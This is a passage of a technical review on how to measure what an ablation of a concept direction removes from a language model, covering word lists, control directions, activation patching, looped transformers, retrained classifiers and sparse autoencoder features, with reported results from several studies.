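The simplest measure is a word's rank in the vocabulary. Ranks are easy to read but coarse, since a word can fall from first to fifth place whether its score drops a lot or hardly at all. A second measure adds up the probabilities of all the words on the list. This shows whether the model is still likely to name the concept in some form, but it hides changes within the list. In the toy vocabulary of "dog", "canine" and "perro", the sum is 100% before and after the ablation, even though the model has switched to Spanish.

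The most informative measure compares each word with unrelated words. Softmax gives word w the probability p_w = e^(z_w)/Z, where z_w is its score and Z is the total over the vocabulary. For a control word c, Z cancels:

log p_w − log p_c = z_w − z_c

If Δ stands for the change caused by the ablation, then

Δlog p_w − Δlog p_c = Δz_w − Δz_c

Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "table", whose direction is at right angles to that of "dog", so its score stays the same. Relative to "table", the score of "dog" changes by −4, "canine" by −2 and "perro" by −0.8. These match the losses from the overlap calculation, so the comparison shows the damage to "canine" that was hidden when its probability didn't change. In a real model, any one control word may also overlap with "dog", so it is safer to average over several.

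The control words should match the list in frequency, starting rank and, above all, language, because an edit can shift the output language. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), removing a language direction at layer 24 of a small Qwen model reduced the share of Chinese characters in its output from 0.890 to 0.176. If removing "dog" also made Spanish less likely, "perro" ("dog") and "mesa" ("table") would both become less likely. With only English controls, a researcher would mistake the drop in "perro" for the loss of the concept.

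A second, held-out word list that plays no part in choosing the direction provides another check. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, used one in an experiment that promotes concepts instead of removing them. In their mixture-of-experts model, a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. They identified a path made up of the experts used most for Chinese religion words, pushed neutral English prompts towards it, and scored English religion words. Since the Chinese and English words share no tokens, the model could not raise its score by repeating the words that defined the path. The total probability of the English words rose to 7.1 times its value under a randomly chosen path on the main list, and to 12.4 times on the held-out list. For money, the probability rose 3.6-fold on the main list but did not rise on the held-out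 list. The researchers suggest that the held-out money words were already common in neutral text and had little room to rise, but the evidence for money still comes from a single list.

### Which directions to remove as controls

Control words show whether an edit to "dog" also affects other words, while control directions show whether some other edit would have harmed the dog words just as much.

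The usual control is a random direction, which should change the activation by the same amount as the real one. In an ablation, this rarely happens without adjustment. *Steering the Language Axis* makes this comparison when adding a direction. Pushing an English prompt along the Chinese direction gave 99.4% Chinese characters, while an equally large push along a random direction gave 2.7%.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* removed the direction of an unrelated word as a control. Removing the direction of the concept in the question preserved 72% of Qwen's correct answers, while removing the control direction preserved 97%. An experiment that removes a set of directions should use a control set of the same size, ideally from the word list of another concept.

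Scoring every word list under every edit also helps detect leakage between concepts. Athmaram and colleagues did this for nine concepts and found that promoting the religion path raised religion words most, as expected. But promoting the nature path raised religion words by 1.67 in log-odds and lowered nature words by 0.40. If they had tested only the nature path and scored only religion words, they might have concluded that the two concepts share a representation. Overlap between the paths did not predict this leakage, so its cause is unclear.

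### Huang and Wang's growing sets of word forms

Huang and Wang worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, which they showed pictures of national flags. They adapted the J-lens to vision-language models and collected the vectors of several tokens for each concept, grouping them into sets that each include all the previous ones.

| Set | Tokens it adds | Examples for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| F₀ | The name, with a leading space | " bicycle" |
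| F≤1 | Variants in capitalization and spacing | " Bicycle" |
| F≤2 | Other single-token words: inflections, aliases and translations | " bicycles", " bike" |
| F≤3 | First tokens of longer forms | "b", " B" |

To edit a whole set, they put its vectors into the columns of a matrix B. The matrix P = BB⁺ then picks out the part of an activation that lies in their span. The edit replaces this part with the corresponding part from a second run of the model and keeps the rest:

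h′ = (I − P)h + P h_other

The second run can use a different flag, which makes the edit resemble a swap, or a plain grey image, which makes it resemble a removal. With the grey image, the model still receives whatever that image puts in that part of the activation, so the edit is not quite an ablation.

Huang and Wang used the grey image to compute two measures. They asked the model for the capital of the country and kept the cases it got right with the flag and wrong with the grey image. The necessity rate is the share of these cases in which the answer becomes wrong when the grey run's component replaces the flag run's. The sufficiency rate is the share in which the answer becomes right when the flag run's component replaces the grey run's. They also counted the cases that met both conditions.

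When the edited words named the capital itself, the necessity rate rose markedly at F≤3, and the same set restored every answer in the sufficiency test. These results are weak evidence about meaning, because the edit may only have blocked the first token of the answer. The last set adds the opening tokens of longer names, and the model has to produce one of these to write a capital that spans several tokens.

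The more informative version edits the words for the country but not those for the capital. The necessity rate stayed close to zero for every set of word forms, meaning that removing the component along "Canada", "Canadian", 加拿大 and the other forms almost never stopped the model from answering "Ottawa". Restoring that component in the grey run rarely brought back the right answer.

Huang and Wang ran no random-direction control, which weakens the results for the capital's own words, because any large edit might have caused some of that damage. The missing control matters less for the near-zero result, since general damage can't explain an edit that does nothing. When the researchers replaced the component with that of another country's flag and asked for the country, nearly every answer changed to the new country, even with F₀ alone. The country vectors therefore had strong control over which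 country the model named, but they were almost never necessary for giving the capital, which the model could evidently find through other information from the flag.

Replacing one country with another affected answers to the capital question more than removing the country did. Larger sets of word forms redirected more answers, but even F≤3, with about eight directions per concept, redirected fewer than half. In a related experiment with questions about currencies, internet domains and other facts, F≤1 did about as well as F₀ and the broader sets did better, so other words for the country help more than variations in capitalization and spacing. Going from F₀ to F≤2 raised the average success rate in all nine models that Huang and Wang tested.

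The researchers compared the fixed word lists with sets that an algorithm picks from the whole vocabulary. At each step, the algorithm adds the token whose vector best matches the part of the activation that earlier choices have not explained. For the Canadian flag, a set of 25 tokens included "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". Just five such directions per concept redirected nearly every capital answer, so too few directions can't explain why the word forms worked less well. In one example, swapping only the name tokens of Canada and Australia changed the country to "Australia" but left the capital as "Ottawa". Swapping 25 chosen directions for each country changed the capital to "Canberra".

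The comparison is a little unfair to the word lists. The algorithm uses the activation to choose its directions, which fixing the lists in advance is meant to prevent, although Huang and Wang excluded the answer's own tokens. Its larger reach also comes partly from removing associated words, such as "maple" along with "Canada", and not just other names for the country. Removing even 35 chosen directions made few of the original answers wrong. Putting them back restored about 85% of the capital answers, but only 15% of cases passed both tests. In all three model families, the necessity rate for a set of 25 directions was lower in larger models.

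These interventions don't score translations separately. F≤2 pools them with inflections and aliases, so its advantage over F≤1 could come from "Canadian", from 加拿大 or from both. Translations appear separately only in a readout for the Canadian flag, taken without any edit, where " Canada" ranked first, 加拿大 third, " Canadian" seventh and " canadian" thirty-seventh. The translation ranked above some English forms, so it is a plausible replacement for " Canada" if that token is suppressed. The same set-up could test this directly by removing only the component along " Canada" and recording the rank of every other token in F≤2.

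### What a list of tokens misses

Limiting the list to single-token words excludes many ordinary words, and the excluded words differ between models. Zheng and Shani mapped the same vocabulary of 9,061 concepts onto three model families. Falcon3 has single tokens for 23,992 words in these concepts, while Llama and Qwen2.5 each have them for fewer than 15,000. A list of twenty synonyms for one model could shrink to twelve for another, so a comparison between the two would partly reflect differences between their tokenizers.

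Adding first tokens, as F≤3 does, is a poor remedy. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a prompt about an object whose gravity traps light. The J-lens shows "black", which fits "black hole" and "black coffee" equally well. To measure the problem, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". The vector for the first fragment was closer to the original word's vector than to those of the other 499 words in only 29 to 58% of cases, and averaging the two fragments did not help much.

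Their own method has the model read the whole phrase in a fixed prompt and takes the phrase's vector from the activations over a neutral sentence that follows. This identified the original word in at least 98% of cases. When the method also had to generate the candidate phrases, it ranked the right one in the top ten for 23 to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. When the right phrase was already among the candidates, it did so for 80 to 99%. A frozen list supplies its candidates in advance, so it could include phrases like "black hole" or "guide dog" under this easier condition. However, these results count a high rank at any layer in a middle band as a success, and they don't measure whether an ablated model could still write the phrase.

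Ambiguous tokens cause the opposite error, because a list that includes them also counts uses that don't express the concept. In Zheng and Shani's vocabulary, the token "safety" belongs to nine concepts and "protection" to 22. One of the nine includes "safety" only because the token begins the longer word "safetylines". In the sentence about the sun, the model gave each of the two words a probability of about 32%. Adding these suggests a 64% chance that the model will express the concept they share. Zheng and Shani instead divide each token's probability equally among its concepts, which gives the shared concept 5%. Neither figure is clearly right, so researchers have to fix the counting rule in advance along with the words.

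Coverage of translations is uneven. A common Chinese name such as 加拿大 may be one token, but words in languages with little training text often split into several tokens and are left off the list. A frozen list may therefore test translations only into languages whose words the tokenizer often keeps whole. Taking the list from the model's own readout is a poor solution, because a list drawn from one model would hardly fit another. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared the twenty words that a concept's vector promotes most in each of three models. The overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words, averaged only 0.028, though this was well above chance.

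A prompt can also refer to a concept by describing it, and no list of tokens can contain a description like "the animal that barks". Researchers who remove concepts from image generators routinely test their methods on descriptions. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) tried to stop an image generator from drawing airplanes, then prompted it with phrases like "a sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". Across ten object categories, its method failed on 2% of paraphrased prompts, compared with 10% and 13.8% for two earlier methods.

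A text can also stay close to a concept in meaning without using any of the listed words. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instructed models to avoid a concept rather than ablating it. Words from the forbidden list appeared in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt invited them and in none after the instruction. But by a measure of semantic similarity, the text remained slightly closer to the forbidden concept than text from prompts that had never involved it. This difference, which the word list missed, was real but small (0.012).

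### A fixed reader can fail while the information remains

Even a complete word list measures the model along fixed directions, so if an edit changes those directions, the measurement can collapse although the information is still there. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be.

They gave four models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and estimated a ten-dimensional subspace in which the languages differ. They removed this subspace from the activations at one middle layer, then tested how well two linear classifiers could identify a problem's language from the edited activations. The frozen classifier was trained on the original activations, and the retrained classifier was trained on edited activations and tested on edited problems it had not seen. Guessing would score about 9%.

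| Model | Frozen, language subspace removed | Frozen, general subspace removed | Retrained, language subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retraining the classifier showed that all the information about language survived the edit, in directions that the frozen classifier had not relied on. Retrained accuracy never fell below 99.7% at any layer, subspace size or strength that Punglia and colleagues tried. In three of the four models, the frozen classifier's results alone would suggest that the edit erased most of this information.

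The "general" subspace consists of the ten directions in which activations vary most, estimated without language labels. Removing it reduced the frozen classifiers' accuracy about as much as removing the language subspace did, so that large drop isn't evidence that the language subspace is specific to language. Removing ten random directions left their accuracy at 100%, so using only the random control would have made the language subspace look highly specific.

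For partial removals, the survival of the information is a matter of algebra. If U holds the subspace's directions as columns of length one at right angles to each other, removing a fraction λ gives h′ = h − λUUᵀh. For any λ below 1, the original can be computed back exactly:

h = h′ + (λ/(1 − λ))UUᵀh′

So halving a concept's component can never destroy information, however much it changes the output. The component disappears only at λ = 1, and the classifier still identified the language then from the remaining information.

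A word list resembles the frozen classifier because the unembedding rows that score its tokens are also fixed. But the model uses these rows, unlike the classifier, to compute its own output, so if every token on the list has become unlikely at the output, the model is unlikely to write those tokens next. The list can't establish that the concept has gone from the activations. To test that, a researcher would train a new classifier after the ablation, for instance to tell passages about dogs from passages about cats.

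A retrained classifier's success shows that the information is available to a classifier, but not that the model uses it. For this test, Punglia and colleagues edited each layer in isolation and did not pass the result on to later layers.

### Letting the model write

Free generation avoids some of these problems. The ablated model writes a few paragraphs or answers open questions, and a judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly the text expresses the concept. *AXBENCH* (2025) uses this approach to evaluate methods for steering language models. A judge can recognize "guide dog", a Hungarian translation of "dog" or "the animal that barks" even if nobody listed them in advance.

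Measuring the text a model writes can give a different result from measuring its word probabilities. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted the money path, money words became 3.6 times as likely as under a random path, but their share of the generated text stayed near 1%. Religion words became seven times as likely, but the words on the list still had a total probability of only 0.83% at each step. Measuring the list's probabilities would have shown a clear effect that a reader of the text would not notice. The same could happen with an ablation that makes rare synonyms even rarer.

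The judge should rate language mixing as well as the concept. *From Stories to Features* added concepts to prompts in seven languages and had the judge give two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the text expressed the concept and one for how much it mixed languages. Results from Punglia and colleagues show why the second score is useful. Their most accurate edit raised Qwen2.5's share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and answers that were both correct and in the right language became less common. A concept ablation could likewise appear to remove a Spanish word when the model has only stopped writing in Spanish.

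A judge's verdicts can vary between runs. Zheng and Shani ran theirs three times on each sentence for this reason, even though it only had to answer the fairly narrow question of whether one word can replace another. A judge that knows which concept the researchers removed may also find traces of it in any text about pets. Researchers therefore need to fix the judge's instructions in advance, like the word list, and have it rate outputs from the real ablation and from the control directions in random order, without knowing which is which.

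## What survives when one direction is removed

After a researcher removes the direction for "dog", a model may still answer that the animal that barks has four legs. Other word forms may still carry the concept, the removed vector may be a poor estimate of the direction, later layers may have rebuilt what was lost, or the model may never have used that direction for this question. Only the first explanation bears directly on lexical and semantic scope, but the correct answer is consistent with all four. Each explanation requires a different follow-up experiment.

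| Why the answer might survive | Follow-up experiment | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other word forms carry the concept | Remove their vectors as well | The model loses the answer, but keeps it when the researcher removes equally many vectors for another concept |
| The vector is a poor estimate | Estimate the direction by another method and remove only the new one | The model loses the answer |
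| Later layers rebuild the concept | Repeat the removal in all later layers, or block their access to the text | The model loses the answer |
| The task never used the direction | Make the same removal in a task on the same text that needs the concept | The model fails that task but still passes the original one |

Several explanations can be true at once, and no published experiment runs all four tests on one concept. Some studies include parts of these tests. They removed J-lens vectors, each of which is the direction that most raises one token's score.

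### A language transplanted into another text

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used the language of a passage as the concept. Each prompt for Qwen3.6-27B began with a table that assigned arbitrary letters to four languages, such as K for Japanese and V for Swedish. After a three-sentence passage, the prompt asked which letter corresponded to the passage's language, so the model had to identify the language and then look up its letter. Because the answer was a letter, removing a language's name couldn't simply block the answer.

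The experiment uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the target prompt contains a Japanese passage and the donor prompt a Swedish one. Mazaheri replaced the target's residual vectors at a single layer with those from the donor's last tokens. If the patch carries the information "Swedish", the model should look up Swedish in the target's table and answer V. The donor's own table usually gives Swedish a different symbol, so copying the donor's answer would normally produce the wrong letter.

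A patch could also just confuse the model. It would then guess among the four symbols and choose V about as often as either of the other two wrong ones. Mazaheri therefore subtracted the average rate of those two symbols from the rate of V. For patches at layer 39 of 64, the difference was 0.30 to 0.40, depending on how donors were paired with targets. Patches at layers 24 to 33 had no clear effect. With patches at layer 48 or later, the model answered the original question correctly only about a fifth of the time, so these patches probably replace the finished computation along with the language.

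Removing only the J-lens vector for the donor's language from the transplanted activation lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 0.113 to 0.193 at layer 39 and by 0.080 to 0.147 at layer 42. These drops were 19 to 46% of the rate before the removal, and a smaller run gave a 50% drop, so at least half of the patch's effect survived in every case.

| Direction removed at layer 39 | Fall in the rate of the predicted answer |
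|---|---|
| Donor's language | 0.113 to 0.193 |
| Donor's language, made orthogonal to the other 19 | 0.127 to 0.213 |
| Random direction | −0.013 to 0.007 |
| Other languages, on average | −0.017 to 0.015 |
| Most damaging other language | 0.014 to 0.042 |

The random control is stricter than usual because Mazaheri scaled it to remove exactly as much from the activation as the real ablation did. The real vector's effect also grew steadily with the amount removed, from 0.062 for a quarter of the component to 0.188 for all of it in one run, while the controls' effects stayed flat.

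Another complication is that the 20 language vectors overlap, with an average cosine of 0.50. By the ablation formula, removing "Swedish" lowers the score of a typical other language by half as much as it lowers the score of Swedish. The vectors would overlap this much if each were an equal mix of a part common to all languages and a part specific to one. Each vector would then be (c + s)/√2, where c is the common part, s is the specific part, and all these parts are orthogonal unit vectors. The dot product of the vectors for two different languages would be c·c/2 = 1/2. Removing "Swedish" might therefore do its damage by weakening the general idea of a language.

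To test this, Mazaheri subtracted from each language's vector everything that combinations of the other 19 could reproduce. Removing what remains leaves the scores of the other languages unchanged, yet it reduced the predicted answers at least as much as removing the whole vector did. Removing another language took out about as much of the activation (9.6 units, against 9.5) but barely reduced them. The part of the vector specific to Swedish is therefore enough to cause the damage.

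The design also limits the possible explanations for why the other half of the effect survived. Later layers can still use information from the target's passage, but that passage is Japanese, so it would restore "Japanese" and the answer K. The information that kept V common must therefore have come from the transplanted activation, although later layers may have converted it back into the "Swedish" direction.

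### Five forms of "Korean"

Other words for the same language could account for the surviving half. Mazaheri shows the J-lens readout for a Korean passage. At layer 42, when the prompt asks for the symbol, five forms of the same concept, in two scripts, rank highest. The first three are "Korean", 韩语 ("the Korean language") and 韩国 ("South Korea"). When the prompt asks whether the same passage contains a question mark, "sentences", 句子 ("sentence") and "sentence" rank highest at that layer, and "Korean" ranks 6,349th.

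The removal experiment deleted only the vector for the English name, "Korean". The vector for 韩语, the Chinese name for Korean, may well have kept much of the concept in place. Making the deleted vector orthogonal to those of the other 19 languages does not address this, because 韩语 refers to the same language.

韩语 ranks second in the readout, but this doesn't establish that it influenced the answer, and it may have contributed little. The example is a single passage, and a high rank in the readout is a poor guide to influence on the answer. In a separate comparison, Mazaheri patched three components at layer 39. They raised the donor's language in the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the whole residual stream made the model choose the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, while patching only the output of the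 attention block did so in one.

The direct test would remove all five forms together and compare the loss with the loss from removing five forms of another language. Huang and Wang came close to this for countries, using growing sets of word forms, but their experiment used flags and edited a different model.

### One direction against ten

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares narrow and wide removals in three models. Qwen3.6-27B runs its 64 layers once. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn runs a core of four layers sixteen times, with two layers before the core and two after it. The researchers took prompts that each model had answered correctly, removed a direction at every token position across a band of layers, and counted how many answers remained correct.

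| Removed | Qwen (36 prompts) | Ouro (42) | Huginn (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in the prompt | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten directions fitted to the activation | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Most answers survive when the concept's own direction is removed. Scores stayed perfect when the researchers removed an unrelated word's direction, which shows that the losses depend on which direction they remove. This control is weaker than Mazaheri's, though, because it probably takes much less out of the activation. Removing the answer's direction did more damage than removing the concept's in all three models, most of all in Huginn. The paper attributes this order to how directly each model's activations already correspond to output words.

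The effect of the wider removal depends on what the ten directions represent. For each layer and position, an algorithm first picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation. It subtracts what that vector explains, picks the best match for the remainder, and continues until it has ten. The researchers made this selection on an unedited run. If the columns of Q are ten unit vectors at right angles that span the same space, the removal is

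h′ = h − QQᵀh

This procedure tends to avoid selecting different forms of one word, because subtracting "dog" leaves little for "dogs" to explain. Two selected tokens differed only in capitalization or number at 0.1 to 0.3% of the layers and positions, compared with 30 to 37% when the eight highest-ranked tokens were used instead. The procedure can still select translations of the same word. On a riddle about Italian currency, it selected the English word "Italy" 344 times in Qwen and the Chinese word for Italy 102 times.

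The ten directions therefore cover much of what the model is likely to output at that point, rather than ten names for one concept, and the procedure doesn't exclude the answer. In Ouro and Huginn, removing the answer's vector alone eliminated most correct responses. The drop to 0 and 4% shows that ablating a single direction leaves much useful content behind, but not how much of that content consists of synonyms.

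Qwen lost few additional answers when the researchers removed ten directions instead of one. Fifty such directions account for only 4.3% of the variance in its activations, compared with 10.2% in Huginn and 21.5% in Ouro, so ten may have missed most of what Qwen was using.

### How later computation restores a concept

In Ouro, the effect of each removal also depends on the loop in which it is applied. When applied only in the second loop, the narrow removal left all 42 answers in place and the wide one left 6. When applied only in the last loop, the narrow removal left 32 and the wide one left none.

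According to the paper, the concept survives because later loops rebuild it. Ouro is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of every loop, so each loop puts its results into a form close to output words. The next loop converts them back into its own internal form and can also attend to the text again. If the direction for "France" is removed in loop 2, loop 3 can restore it using the word in the prompt and the remaining content at that position, which may still indicate the country. Removing ten directions leaves less information for rebuilding the concept.

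The researchers tracked this process in a related experiment that swapped the prompt's concept for another. When a swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Swaps in all the remaining loops succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone.

A swap confined to loop 4, the last loop, succeeded in only 25% of trials. The original answer already ranked first by then, and in the failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Rebuilding in later loops can't explain these failures, so an edit can fail by coming too late as well as too early.

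In the swap trials, the original answer had usually reached the top few places by the end of loop 1. The ablation results don't include such traces, but if the same happened there, the 42 answers may have survived because Ouro no longer needed the concept in loop 2. The loss of ten answers after a removal in the last loop counts against this, since a concept no longer needed in loop 2 should not be needed in loop 4. However, removing "France" so near the output may also lower the score of "Paris" because the two overlap. Checking whether "France" returns to the readout in loop 3 would settle the question more directly.

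Huginn allows a cleaner test of rebuilding because it receives a fresh copy of the encoded prompt each time its core repeats. When the researchers stopped providing this copy from the eighth repetition, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they provided another prompt's encoding instead, the model gave that prompt's answer in all 30 tests. Huginn evidently keeps a concept available by recomputing it from the input.

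In an ordinary transformer, the equivalent test would stop later layers from attending to the passage after an edit. Mazaheri proposes this test but did not run it. When Mazaheri patched in a language at layer 33, it had disappeared by layers 46 to 51. When the patch was made at layer 36, about half of the language remained, and at layer 39, nearly all of it did. This pattern is consistent with the model attending to the original passage again and restoring its language, but the patched value might also clash with the surrounding activations or fade. Also patching the last twelve tokens of the passage made no difference, but this doesn't settle the question because the model could still get the language from the rest of the passage.

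Some apparent rebuilding needs no new computation at all. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions by varying the strength λ of a signal that carries the verdict. At λ = 1 the model is unedited, at 0 the signal no longer favours either verdict, and at −1 it favours the opposite one. If a later component switched on only after the loss, its contribution E should stay flat and then rise beyond some threshold. For most components, they found a straight line instead:

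E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral. If γ is negative, the component counteracts the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at signal strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. An experiment that only removed the signal completely would not have distinguished this steady response from a backup that switches on when the signal is gone.

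*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a set of components from a model, then measures how much this increases the damage from removing each remaining one. Applied to concepts, this method could identify the parts of a model that allow it to keep producing an answer after an ablation. A larger effect would not by itself show whether a component had become active or had stopped opposing the signal.

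### Removing a direction or pushing against it

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that Qwen missed puns when they used negative steering to push its activations away from Chinese expressions such as "what does this mean", but generally not when they ablated the same vectors. Negative steering subtracts a chosen multiple of the vector even if the activation contains little of it, so it can take the component well below zero. Random vectors had little effect, even when the team looked for the strongest push that left the text coherent.

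If the reason is the one given in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an imperfect estimate of the direction, the size of the remainder depends on how good the estimate is. Let u be the true direction, û the estimate, c the cosine between them, and a the amount of signal along u. Subtracting β times the component along û leaves

a(1 − βc²)

along the true direction. Ordinary ablation has β = 1. With a cosine of 0.7, it leaves 1 − 0.49 = 51% of the signal. Doubling the subtraction leaves only 2%, but it also adds an error of size βac√(1 − c²) at right angles to u. In this example the error is as large as the original signal, so a stronger edit may change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

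Wang and colleagues used their audio model to classify recordings as containing a dog, a cat or something else. Removing the "dog" component just before the answer (β = 1) lowered the score for "dog" by 2.8 on average, but changed only 14 of 191 correct answers. Reversing the component (β = 2) changed 53.

The success of negative steering is consistent with a poor estimate of the direction, but it doesn't establish that the original ablation missed its target, because a perfect estimate could give the same result. Removing a signal only takes away evidence for a dog, whereas reversing it can add evidence against one. The model also chooses the highest-scoring answer, so "dog" can lose several points and remain the top answer. A larger reduction will therefore change more answers even if the direction is exactly right.

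A second estimate of the direction is more informative. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which studied derailed answers, fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.82, which is substantial agreement in a space of thousands of dimensions. But if one were exactly right, removing the other would still leave 1 − 0.82² = 33% of the signal. Comparing the estimates also can't reveal an error common to both. For a J-lens vector, a better check would be to compare it with a direction that doesn't depend on output words, such as the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

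In the same study, some derailed answers persisted even when the researchers removed the direction at all 80 layers. If a layer restored the component along that direction, the edit deleted it again before later layers could use it. The remaining behaviour must therefore have relied on something outside the estimated direction.

### When the task doesn't need the concept

Mazaheri's prompts also show that a concept can be present but irrelevant to the task. When the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, a linear classifier could still identify the passage's language from 20 candidates 57.5% of the time, compared with 9% with shuffled labels. The question could be answered without this information, so intact answers after an ablation would not be evidence of the ablation's scope.

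Asking different questions about the same passage exposes this problem. In one comparison, Mazaheri replaced the entire residual vector at layer 39, over the last twelve tokens, with an average from other prompts of the same kind. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on the symbol question and rose by 8 points on the question-mark question. Replacing the whole vector doesn't show which direction mattered. Repeating the comparison while ablating only a single word's vector would show whether that vector affects any task that needs the language.

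This may also be why removing "dog" in the audio model lowered the score for "animal" no more than control edits did. The model may recognize a living creature without first classifying it as a dog. If so, the survival of "animal" is weak evidence about whether the concept of a dog survived.

None of these experiments measured whether the model outputs synonyms. Mazaheri had the model choose among symbols, the looped-transformer study counted correct answers, and Nanda's team judged whether the model recognized a pun or poem. With a small change to Mazaheri's prompts, a researcher could ask for the language of the Korean passage, remove only the vector for "Korean", and record whether the model answers 韩语 (Chinese for "Korean") instead.

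## Features and neurons tied to a language, a word or a meaning

Each J-lens vector comes from a vocabulary token, so a researcher who removes one knows which word it belongs to but has to find out what else it affects. Researchers can also use an algorithm to find recurring components in a model's activations without any information about words, and then work out what each component responds to. Some components respond to a language, some to a grammatical category and some to a particular spelling, and the scope of an ablation depends on which kind is removed.

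### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of ingredients. Its dictionary contains thousands of directions, called features, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. For an activation h, it finds

h = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

where dᵢ is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, fᵢ is its strength, b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the training, which minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. The training uses no labels. People or language models name the features afterwards, by reading the texts that activate each one most.

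To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Feature ablation differs slightly from directional ablation, which removes everything along the direction by subtracting (h·dᵢ)dᵢ. Suppose a French feature has strength 5, a Spanish feature has strength 3, and their directions have a dot product of 0.4. If nothing else contributes, the activation's component along the French direction is 5 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.2. Feature ablation subtracts only the French feature's 5, while directional ablation subtracts all 6.2, including the 1.2 that came from the Spanish feature.

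The two edits differ even more when the feature is inactive. If fᵢ is zero at a position, feature ablation changes nothing there. Ablating a "dog" feature that doesn't respond to "perro" therefore has no effect at the position of "perro".

Feature edits also leave ε unchanged, and the size of ε, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, varies widely between models. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured how closely published autoencoders reproduced activations at the last token of a prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.90 to 0.96 for a Gemma 3 model, 0.45 to 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.26 to 0.55 for a Llama model. If a feature ablation fails in the Llama model, the failure may be due more to the autoencoder's poor reconstruction than to the concept.

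### Suppressing French

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* tests whether feature edits remove knowledge or only change what a model writes. The researchers suppressed features tied to a single language in Gemma 3, then measured how well the model could produce, understand and translate that language. Suppressing one French feature stopped the model from producing French normally, but left intact its comprehension of French and its general reasoning, measured with the multiple-choice test MMLU.

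The researchers conclude that such edits are "shallow, not deep", because they bias the model's output without changing its knowledge. They suspect the same may be true of other edits to activations or neurons, and possibly of fine-tuning.

The result shows that this feature wasn't necessary for understanding French. Other features could have supported comprehension, so it doesn't rule out that some French feature is necessary. One edit's failure to remove knowledge also doesn't mean that every feature edit is shallow. An edit's effect can depend on its strength. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an earlier attempt to remove knowledge, found that setting features to zero was ineffective and had to use negative values instead.

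In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured how specific each feature is to a language. They took its average strength on texts in that language and subtracted its average over nine others. One feature in Gemma 2 2B averaged 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean, and 0.0 on English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which gave it a score of about 15.4 for Chinese.

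These features respond to context as well as to words. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when it stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The Spanish feature therefore does more than detect a list of Spanish words.

Deng and colleagues then removed the directions of the two highest-scoring features for each language. The model's loss rose far more on texts in that language than on texts in other languages. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. It doesn't distinguish producing a language from understanding it. Suppose the next word in a French text is "chien" (dog), and the ablation lowers its probability from 50% to 1% by shifting probability to "dog". The loss on that word rises by ln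 50, or about 3.9, even though the model still understands the sentence. The loss could rise by the same amount in a model that no longer understood French.

The study also shows why removing one feature may not be enough. In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so the features weren't always exclusive to French.

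None of this tests the scope of ablating an individual concept. Suppressing French should block "chien" along with the rest of the French vocabulary but leave "dog" and "canine" available. The edit affects much more than one word form, but its scope isn't semantic, because the model can still express the concept in English. The experiment does add a separate measurement of comprehension.

### When features miss the language signal

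*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) also supports the split between an answer's language and its content. Changing one feature at a single layer shifted a Gemma model's output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French while largely preserving the meaning.

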